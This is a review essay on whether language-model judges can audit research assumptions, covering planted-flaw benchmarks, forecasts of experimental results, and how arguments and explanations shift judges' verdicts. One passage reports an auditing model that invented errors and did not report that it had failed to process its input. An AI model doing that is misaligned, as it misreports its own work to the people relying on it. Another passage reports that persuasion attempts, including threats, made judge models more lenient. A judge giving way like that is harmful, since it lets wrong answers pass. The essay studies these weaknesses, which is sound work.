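A language model can't have memorized published criticism of a planted flaw, because researchers have only just invented the flaw. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses planted flaws to test ARGUS, a system that audits difference-in-differences studies on eleven dimensions: parallel trends, anticipation of the policy, staggered timing, spillovers, the control group, the specification, statistical inference, the sample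 period, concurrent policies, placebo tests and data measurement.

ARGUS does not judge whether an assumption is true. It judges whether the study reports adequate evidence for it, in three steps per dimension:

1. A keyword search picks the four most relevant sections or captions in the paper.
2. A language model labels each passage as highly relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. If all are irrelevant, ARGUS abstains.
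3. Otherwise, the model reads the relevant passages and rates the risk as low, medium or high.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a short environmental-policy study that reported supporting evidence on all eleven dimensions. They made eleven flawed versions, each with one defect. Some defects were omissions, such as a deleted section on placebo tests, and others were passages rewritten to describe a bad design in ordinary prose. In an early attempt, the added sentences contained the phrases the detector searched for, which made the 100 percent detection rate meaningless. The final versions avoid those phrases.

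With GPT-4o as the judge, ARGUS rated the damaged dimension as medium or high risk in 8 of the 11 versions. A program that only matched keywords caught 2. It failed on every rewritten passage, because a description of a bad event study uses the same words as a description of a good one. When Zhang and colleagues gave the keyword program and GPT-4o the same passages, the program still caught 2 flaws and GPT-4o caught 10, so reading for meaning clearly helped.

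But a simpler version of ARGUS caught all 11 flaws. It skipped the search and the relevance check and gave GPT-4o the whole study, with a separate question for each dimension. A single prompt about all 11 dimensions caught 9. The full system missed three flaws, all of them omissions. Because the section had been removed, the search found nothing relevant and ARGUS abstained, while a model given the whole study could detect that the evidence was missing.

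On a larger set of 33 flaws, the full system caught about 75 percent and the simpler version 88 percent. No difference between the versions that used GPT-4o was statistically significant on this set. The results also vary for unknown reasons. In June 2026 the full system caught all 11 of the original flaws, but Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this in July with the same code.

### False alarms on a sound study

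Zhang and colleagues ran the full system with four judge models on the 33 flaws and on the original study:

| Judge model | Planted flaws detected | Sound dimensions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 75% | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 79% | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 94% | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 91% | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Claude Opus 4.8 detected damaged dimensions much more often than GPT-4o, but it also flagged nine of the eleven dimensions before anyone had damaged them, so most of its detections would have happened anyway. It ranked the damaged dimension as the top risk in only 24 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4o.

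If one in five assumptions in a group of studies were flawed and these rates applied, 22 percent of the assumptions that Opus 4.8 flags would be flawed, hardly more than the 20 percent expected in a random selection. A researcher would learn almost nothing from its flags, though it misses few flaws. Of the assumptions that GPT-4o flags, 68 percent would be flawed.

All the false alarm rates come from a single invented study, so they could be very different on another one. Some of the alarms may also have been justified. In one run, GPT-4o flagged the study for not stating how many clusters its standard errors were based on, which is a real gap. Zhang and colleagues meant the study to be sound, but a more capable model may have found more problems in it.

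### Harsh verdicts on real papers

Zhang and colleagues also ran ARGUS with GPT-4o on 26 economics papers. It abstained on about 40 percent of the 286 assessments, almost always because of the relevance check, and rated about 44 percent as high risk. When a single prompt covered the whole paper and allowed GPT-4o to answer "unknown" sparingly, it gave that answer once in 275 assessments.

For five of the papers, two people who had not worked on ARGUS rated all eleven dimensions without seeing its output. They first rated them separately, with an agreement of kappa 0.56, and then settled their differences. ARGUS abstained on 22 of the 55 assessments, although both annotators had found relevant evidence for 19 of those 22. On the other 33, its rating was harsher than the human label 25 times, the same 8 times and never more lenient.

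Most of this harshness arises because ARGUS rates papers as high risk when its own searches fail. A long paper nearly always contains some passage with the right vocabulary, so the search returns something partially relevant and ARGUS doesn't abstain. The judge then fails to find the evidence in that passage, and its instructions are to treat missing evidence as high risk. In a repeat run, 20 of the 22 assessments based on weak passages came out as high risk. GPT-5-mini was also stricter than human reviewers in the medical comparison, but it had the passages the reviewers considered relevant, so poor searches can't explain every harsh judge.

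Zhang and colleagues tried a calibration rule that changes a high rating to medium if the passages were only partially relevant. With the rule, exact agreement with the human labels rose from 8 to 25 of the 33 assessments, but a program that always answered "medium" would have agreed on 26.

Human annotators labelled 26 of the 33 assessments medium, 6 low and 1 high, so always answering "medium" would get 26 right. The calibrated system got 25 right. It matched the annotators on the high assessment and one of the low ones, but it rated 3 of the medium ones high.

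Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, would give the constant answer a score of zero. The calibrated system scored 0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.22 to 0.63, so it may do no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had also derived the rule from errors on the same five papers, measured against an earlier set of labels. People had produced those labels with the help of a language model. The earlier set contained fewer medium ratings, and the rule raised exact agreement with it to only 36 percent. The rule's apparent success therefore depends heavily on how often the annotators chose medium.

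### Faulty reasoning that reviewers did not react to

The questions in ARGUS name each assumption, whereas a general review leaves the model to decide what matters. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether general reviews change when a paper's reasoning is made faulty. Dycke and Gurevych used GPT-4o-mini to edit 133 papers from conferences on AI and language processing. The flawed edits overstated the main finding (for instance, by presenting a correlation as a cause), added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. This produced 391 flawed versions, alongside 540 versions with harmless changes such as British spelling.

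The reviewing systems included five models given plain prompts (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Phi-4), two models trained on peer reviews, and a system of several cooperating agents. Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews of each edited paper with the review of the original. They counted comments about soundness, measured the share of positive statements and recorded the overall score.

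The flawed edits did not change any of these measures significantly more than the harmless edits did for any system. To check that their method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that added one comment about the flaw and lowered its score. The difference showed up in all three measures. On a combined scale, the simulated reviewer's reaction was 1.70 standard deviations, while the largest reaction from a real system was 0.13.

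Some of the edits were mild. One changed a claim that a speech model outperformed earlier speech models and text-only baselines into a claim that it outperformed all existing models. Three researchers checked a sample of 92 flawed versions and judged that 90 percent of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones. Human reviewers did not review the edited papers, so nobody knows whether they would have reacted more than the models did. A model might also mention a flaw in place of another criticism, which would leave the measures unchanged.

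### Asking directly for the error

Models do better when researchers ask them to find errors rather than write a review, though the errors can still be hard to find. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built the *FLAWS* benchmark from papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 extracted each paper's main claims and altered the text to undermine one of them, which produced 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read each paper and listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first.

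| Judge model (2025) | Error in the first passage | Error in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |

These numbers are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded every error that a model could find again after planting it, along with others that it rated too easy. Only 7 percent of GPT-5's errors and 39 percent of Gemini's survived these filters. Even so, GPT-5 later found 31 percent of its own surviving errors. The later scoring was more lenient, and a model may also miss an error in one run and catch it in another.

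In a manual check of 59 errors from each model, people judged 90 percent of Gemini's and 97 percent of GPT-5's to be valid. But Xi and colleagues did not run the models on the unaltered papers, so the false alarm rate is unknown. GPT-5 typically listed nine passages per paper, compared with four for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least some of GPT-5's higher detection rate comes from making more guesses.

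### Newer models

Models from 2026 do considerably better on planted flaws, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and the commercial service Reviewer3 caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Litvak also cites *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a test on papers from eight fields including econometrics, in which the best system found 71.6 percent of the planted errors.

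All seven errors that every system missed in the psychology papers were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, but no model flagged it. This matters for exclusion restrictions because an invalid instrument often affects the outcome through a route that the paper never mentions.

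Litvak had to make the errors subtler after the models easily found the first batch, so the number GPT-5.5 caught, 71, partly reflects how hard the final errors were to find. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch those 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by testing twelve reviewing systems on clean copies of 30 papers from astrophysics and machine learning, as well as on copies with a total of 357 planted errors. Most systems had a false positive rate below 10 percent. But the planted errors were objective ones in things like equations, numbers and citations, which a model can often check. The same systems might raise many more false alarms about untestable assumptions.

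False alarms can also depend on how much text a model gets at once. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro recovered 50 percent of planted errors when it read one document at a time, and 2.8 percent when it read a large batch. It did not report that it had failed to process the batch, and it listed absurd errors that were in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel".

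*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding test of judgment. It has 1,858 pairs of experiment designs based on well-regarded machine-learning papers. Both designs in a pair are plausible, but one contains a methodological flaw, such as a comparison that changes two things at once. The edit that introduced the flaw typically altered only 2 percent of the text. A judge model saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the sounder design both times.

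Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9 percent of the pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing and 43 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5 reached about 79 percent, with Opus 5 judging the 8 percent of pairs that Fable 5 declined. Checks by human validators suggest that only about 86 percent of the pairs contain a clear flaw, so even a perfect judge would probably score below 100 percent.

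A judge of an untestable assumption normally has no sound version to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had the models score each design separately, Opus 5 did best, but it gave the sound design a higher score in only 68.8 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent. Much of its skill at comparing designs evidently doesn't carry over to judging one alone.

In their explanations, the models often identified the flaw and then excused it. Some explanations treated it as standard practice, while others repeated the flawed design's justification or took the design's extra detail as a sign of rigour. The models could excuse flaws in the same way when an instrument appears in many published papers. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw improved their choices, and naming the type of flaw improved them further. For a new instrument, though, a researcher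 usually doesn't know which type of flaw to name.

### What a missing flag is worth

An assumption can still be false when a judge with a high detection rate for planted flaws raises no objection to it. Suppose again that one in five assumptions is false, and that the judge flags 75 percent of the false ones and 9 percent of the true ones, as GPT-4o did in the ARGUS test. Then only about 6 percent of the unflagged assumptions are false, compared with 20 percent of all the assumptions.

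But this calculation assumes that the judge detects real violations as often as planted ones. If the false assumptions instead fail for reasons nobody has described, the judge might flag only 9 percent of them, the same rate as for the true ones. Then 20 percent of the unflagged assumptions would be false, the same share as before the judge read anything. Its score on the planted flaws would be the same in both cases, because researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of.

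## Plausibility verdicts compared with later experimental results

Experiments can test a judge model on results that nobody expected, whereas researchers who plant flaws for a model to find can plant only those they have thought of. If a model rates a compound as likely to slow the growth of a tumour, a laboratory can try the compound and find out whether the model was right, whatever experts believed beforehand. But no laboratory can test the claim that rain affected African wars only through economic growth.

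### Picking out the published hypothesis

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, the model received a summary of earlier research, the research question, the published hypothesis and 15 alternatives, and had to list the five most plausible of the 16 hypotheses. It put the published hypothesis first for 16.6 percent of the papers, compared with 6.25 percent for random guessing, and in the top five for 41.7 percent, compared with 31 percent for guessing.

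Rajwal and colleagues also tested seven smaller open-weight models without asking them for a verdict. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each model read the summary and the question, followed by one of the hypotheses, and the score measured how well it had predicted the hypothesis's n tokens:

score = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | all the text before it)

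A lower score means more predictable text. If a hypothesis has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, its score is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30)/3 = 1.46. A hypothesis with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would score 1.01 and rank higher. A second version of the score replaces the logarithm of the probability with the token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. In the pooled results for both versions and all seven models, the published hypothesis ranked first for 33.0 percent of the papers, twice the figure for GPT-5.

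Rajwal and colleagues read this as evidence that a model's own probabilities are a better signal of scientific correctness than a prompted ranking. But a published hypothesis is only one that somebody pursued, so it may be false, and some of the alternatives may be true. They prompted GPT-5 for the most plausible hypotheses but scored it on whether its picks included the published one. In earth science, the published hypothesis reached GPT-5's top five for only 18.5 percent of the papers, well below chance. GPT-5 apparently ranked the alternatives higher there, and without experiments nobody can tell whether that ranking was wrong.

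Natural wording also raises a text's probability. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that experts wrote the published hypotheses, which may simply read better than the alternatives. Memorisation is a smaller concern, because the best results came from two Llama models whose training data ended in December 2023, before the papers appeared.

The best single result gives another reason for doubt. With the logit version, Llama 3.2 1B ranked the published hypothesis first for 53.1 percent of the papers, up from 32.2 percent with probabilities. A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a term that is the same for every possible next token. Ordinary training doesn't determine this term, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The whole improvement therefore came from a term unrelated to the probability the model gave the words it read.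 The same term cut the result for Gemma 2 2B from 35.2 to 13.5 percent. The term probably reflects some quirk of the text rather than scientific merit.

The comparison with GPT-5 is also partly unfair. No model was tested both ways, so the gap could come from the models rather than the method. Rajwal and colleagues also treated every published hypothesis outside GPT-5's top five as if it had ranked last. With that scoring, they report that GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis above a given alternative only 37.4 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Spreading the hypotheses outside the top five evenly over places 6 to 16 raises the figure to about 57 percent.

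### Predicting results in the natural sciences

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, an earlier test that used the same kind of score with a better answer key. Each item pairs a real abstract from a neuroscience journal with a version altered to report different findings. The version with the lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the score above) counts as the model's choice. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models picked the real findings 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists.

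*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) complicates this success by showing that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. A model can evidently do well by learning which terms and findings often occur together, without following an argument from premise to conclusion. Such patterns can be real knowledge about the brain, but they are less useful for a question that few papers discuss.

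In a newer test, *SciPredict*, models have to state the result themselves. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered without web access. They got 14 to 26 percent of the questions right, while human specialists got about 20 percent. Some of the newer models may have been trained on a few of the papers, but this would only have raised their scores.

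The specialists were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5 percent on the questions they rated lowest and about 80 percent on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. The models did better on questions the specialists had rated as feasible, so some results were easier for both groups, but the models' own ratings did not identify them. A judge model with this weakness could not use its ratings to decide when to abstain.

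### Forecasting social and economic experiments

Models have a longer record of success with experiments on people. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4, a 2023 model, simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments. They compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict 469 effects, and the predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, although GPT-4 consistently overestimated effect sizes.

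Other early results depended heavily on the model and the question. In *Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results From a Complex Behavioural Science Study?*, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 economic field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Some of the original results may have been in GPT-4's training data.

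*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the strictest recent test. Models without web access read the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and forecast the size of each effect. Vivalt used only papers whose results first appeared after a model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Vivalt also searched talks, CVs and news reports for earlier disclosures, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. The models recalled none from the papers in the sample but did recall some from papers Vivalt had excluded.

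GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but most of the effects were small. Predicting the average effect from the other papers every time would have given a median error of 0.082. Measured by squared error, GPT-6 Astra improved on that rule by 39 percent, or by about 55 percent after a correction for sampling noise in the studies. Each model still beat the rule after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones that model had predicted best, so a few leaked results can't explain the success. There were no human forecasts for comparison.

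These models estimated their own uncertainty well, unlike the models in the natural science test. Each gave ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. The difference between the two tests may be partly due to newer models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also did well and are only slightly newer than the best models Sehwag and colleagues tested. The type of question probably matters too, because a typical economic experiment has a small effect of a familiar kind, whereas a new chemical reaction may have no close precedent.

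### Experts' ratings before and after the work

In AI research, experts' advance ratings of ideas have been a poor guide to the results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for research on language models that experts had already rated. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of them, and human researchers had written the other 19. A randomly assigned researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then rated the finished projects from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

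| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall score, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall score, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The experts had clearly preferred the AI ideas in advance. Once researchers had carried out the projects, the human ideas scored slightly higher, although the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure used in both rounds. Changes to the plans explain little of this. The researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI projects, but leaving those projects out gave the same result.

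The reviewers who judged the ideas before the experiments had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The later reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that few had mentioned earlier. An economist given a convincing story about an instrument could make a similar mistake by judging how interesting the study would be if the instrument were valid.

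Advance ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas (95 percent interval roughly −0.48 to 0.32) and 0.16 for human ideas (roughly −0.32 to 0.57). These intervals are wide because there were few ideas, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The later scores are also opinions, and disagreement among reviewers would push the correlation towards zero. Even so, a judge model that perfectly reproduced the experts' advance ratings would have favoured the wrong group of ideas. Many studies assess judges by their agreement with scientists' ratings of untested hypotheses, but high agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge can identify which hypotheses will succeed.

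### Learning from results instead of ratings

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing methods from AI papers had won on more benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each contained at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The search tool that supplied background papers could return only earlier ones.

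The trained model picked the winner in 77 percent of the test pairs, compared with about 52 percent before training. A prediction counted only if the model gave the same answer when the order of the two ideas was swapped. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders only 25 percent of the time, though Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. They checked for shortcuts, such as always choosing the newer idea, and found that these explained little of the accuracy.

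On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for a majority vote of five experts. The approximate intervals, 50 to 77 percent and 35 to 63 percent, overlap, so the system's lead over the experts is less certain than its gain from training. The system was also right in 63.6 percent of comparisons among 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas.

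More recent models can do something similar without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then tested the changes and analysed 269 of them. Because the experiments were new, no model could have read the results, though the eight tasks were old public competitions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the measured effects (a correlation of 0.70). The weakest model, Kimi K3, was right 69 percent of the time and had an R² of 0.13. The study had no human comparison.

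If the scores are bell-shaped, an R² of 0.49 means that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest gives on average about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea. But the models proposing the ideas were told to make the program worse half the time, which spread the results out and probably made them easier to predict. A researcher choosing among ideas that are all meant to help would benefit less from the ranking.

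Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. Opus 5.5's predictions, for example, rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. However, a forecaster that can explain only half of the variation in results should make predictions that are less extreme than the results. Their figures imply that the actual result rose by about 0.49/0.61 = 0.8 for each unit that Opus 5.5 predicted, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme, like those of GPT-4 in the survey experiments. Encouragingly, the models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models.

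### When the setting changes

An instrument that is valid in one country may be invalid in another, so a judge has to notice when a finding no longer applies. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests a related ability using findings from leading economics and finance journals. A model receives a study's setting, treatment and outcome, and predicts whether the study reported a positive, negative, mixed or statistically insignificant effect. In the harder version, it also receives the result of a related study. In one example, the model is given the effect of a subsidy on insurance take-up in rural China and has to predict the effect for a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts.

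In the latest version, from October 2026, 19 models averaged 74.75 percent on 415 such pairs. Simply copying the result of the related study would have scored 70.12 percent. The related result helped when the two studies agreed and hurt when they didn't:

| | Without the related result | With the related result |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies agree (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| The two studies differ (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 44.3% |

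The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.6 percent on the pairs that differed, so not all models share the weakness. Three economists, who each answered ten questions, scored 47.2 percent on the pairs that differed. The commercial models scored 36.3 percent on the same questions, but the sample is too small to show who is better.

Models may have read many of these papers. When Lee and colleagues asked commercial models for the source of a finding, the models correctly named the title, an author and the journal 22.7 percent of the time. Average accuracy was only slightly lower, at 72.2 percent, on 101 pairs whose study to be predicted came out after August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell further, from 90.6 to 82.2 percent. The newer pairs covered different topics and sources, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop came from unfamiliarity with the papers.

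Many of the published effects in the answer key come from instrumental variables or difference-in-differences, so they are correct only if those methods' untestable assumptions hold. If an invalid instrument gave the wrong sign, a model would score a point for predicting that sign. The economic experiments that Vivalt used are less exposed to this problem because nearly all of them assigned the treatment at random.

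### Whether the skill carries over to untestable assumptions

Judging an instrument takes some of the same knowledge as forecasting. To reject rainfall as an instrument, for example, a model might have to predict that heavy rain closes roads or that drought raises food prices. Recent models have been successful at forecasting effects, which is a reason to take their objections to an instrument seriously. A model that can estimate the size of an instrument's direct effect on the outcome would be especially useful, because the bias depends on that size.

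But a model can forecast an experiment's result accurately without identifying how the effect comes about. In the earlier numerical example, a one-unit rise in the instrument adds 0.02 to the outcome through the treatment and 0.04 directly. An experiment that assigned the instrument by lottery would find a total effect of 0.06. A model that forecast 0.06 would be right even if it attributed the whole effect to the treatment. The exclusion restriction requires the direct effect to be zero, and the experiment does not measure the direct effect separately.

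Exclusion is also a claim that an effect is absent, and models are bad at predicting absent effects. In tests by Lee and colleagues, models recognised only 19 percent of the results that were not statistically significant. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would make their results hard for any forecaster to predict. Still, a model might reject most instruments because it expects nearly everything to have an effect, or accept most of them because it has learned to repeat standard defences.

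Training is another obstacle. GPT-4.1 improved from 52 to 77 percent because Wen and colleagues trained it on thousands of results. No such results exist for exclusion, so a judge of instruments has to learn from opinions, discredited cases or planted flaws. A forecaster can also do well by learning what is typical, such as that most economic interventions have small effects. This may help little with proposed instruments, since researchers usually choose them because they look valid.

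In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found that models predicting behaviour from descriptions of psychological tasks often relied on accidental patterns. Their predictions could fail badly under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, and standard validation did not reveal the problem. Experiments eventually expose such failures when predictions can be tested, but a model judging untestable assumptions could keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

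Some experiments and natural comparisons come closer to testing the skill in question. One example is Sarsons's test of whether rain still predicts riots in dam-fed Indian districts. Researchers could ask judge models to forecast the results of many such comparisons before anyone runs them. Accurate forecasts would show that a model can predict direct effects, which ordinary forecasting tests do not measure. However, they would provide no evidence about routes that exist only in places where the instrument affects the treatment.

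## How wording, arguments and authorship change a verdict

Researchers can find some of a judge model's errors without knowing the right answers. They ask the model about the same claim twice, changing only something that doesn't affect whether the claim is true, such as the phrasing or the order of the options. If the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This works as well for an untestable assumption, such as an exclusion restriction, as for a claim that an experiment could check.

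The method also gives a minimum error rate. If a judge reverses its verdict on 30 percent of claims, at least 15 percent of its verdicts are wrong, because exactly one of the two verdicts in each reversal must be an error. The true rate can be much higher, since the judge may give the same wrong verdict both times. For example, a judge that accepts every claim never reverses a verdict, but it is wrong whenever it should reject one.

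Repeating an identical prompt doesn't reveal these errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, both from 2025, almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. They also favored answers in a particular position more strongly than the other 19 judges did.

### Arguments for and against a claim

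A judge usually sees an exclusion restriction together with an argument for it. Such arguments are sometimes relevant, because they may contain facts that the judge did not know. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having GPT-4o write one argument for and one against every claim, so the existence of a decent argument was no evidence that a claim was true.

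Palta and colleagues used one correct and one wrong answer to each of 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People gave 3,000 ratings, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), to answers shown with an argument for, an argument against or both. Human ratings of the answers without arguments came from an earlier study. Seventeen language models gave 13,600 ratings across all four conditions. These models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and GPT-4.5, are now old, and none of the answers were scientific claims.

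The table shows how far the average rating moved from the rating without arguments. Each cell gives the results for both sets of questions.

| | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, argument for | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
| Wrong answer, argument against | −0.49, −0.45 | −0.74, −0.76 | −0.45, −0.47 |
| Wrong answer, both | +0.05, −0.17 | +0.16, +0.25 | +0.22, +0.30 |
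| Correct answer, argument for | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
| Correct answer, argument against | −1.39, −1.08 | −1.70, −1.74 | −1.09, −1.21 |
| Correct answer, both | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.60, −0.54 | −0.32, −0.36 |

A favourable argument raised the OpenAI models' average rating of wrong answers from just above "technically possible" to just above "plausible". People's ratings rose about half as much. A preference for GPT-4o's writing doesn't explain the difference, because ratings from other companies' models rose nearly as much as those from OpenAI's.

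People were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, though. Favourable arguments lowered their ratings of correct answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. This narrowed the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers by 0.7 to 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for the OpenAI models. The models' main problem was that their ratings rose, so more wrong answers would clear a fixed pass mark.

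Showing both arguments removed most of this inflation, but it also lowered the ratings of correct answers, so the gap between correct and incorrect answers stayed narrow. Han's judge read only favourable arguments when it scored 6,000 candidate instruments, because each card explained why the instrument satisfied the three conditions. If favourable arguments affect ratings of instruments as they affect ratings of everyday claims, the cards raised the scores of the weakest candidates most.

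### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models that can process images as well as text. The models saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, 96 wrong and 84 correct, and an explanation for each.

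Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers on average. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7 percent. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6 percent instead of 23.3 percent. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R is the share of correct answers it rejects, then

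d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means that it accepts more readily. Using the average shares, d′ is 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and found an average fall in c of 0.39, with no clear change in d′. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient.

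In the earlier screening example, a judge accepts 80 percent of 20 valid instruments and 30 percent of 80 invalid ones. This leniency, a drop of 0.39 in c, would raise those rates to 89 and 45 percent. The share of accepted instruments that are valid would then fall from 40 to 33 percent, even though the judge's ability to tell valid instruments from invalid ones is unchanged.

An explanation made the judges more lenient only if it supported the specific answer. Generic text formatted as an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, which on average worked no better than a plain explanation. An honest economist's ordinary defence of an instrument could therefore sway a judge as much as a deliberate attempt to persuade it.

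The strongest judges were the least swayed by explanations for wrong answers. The eight open-weight models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation. Four of the six commercial models also rejected fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. On a second dataset, however, explanations lowered Luna's rejection rate from 75 to about 70 percent. All of these judges could check the explanation against a picture, but a judge of an exclusion restriction has nothing comparable to check the defence against.

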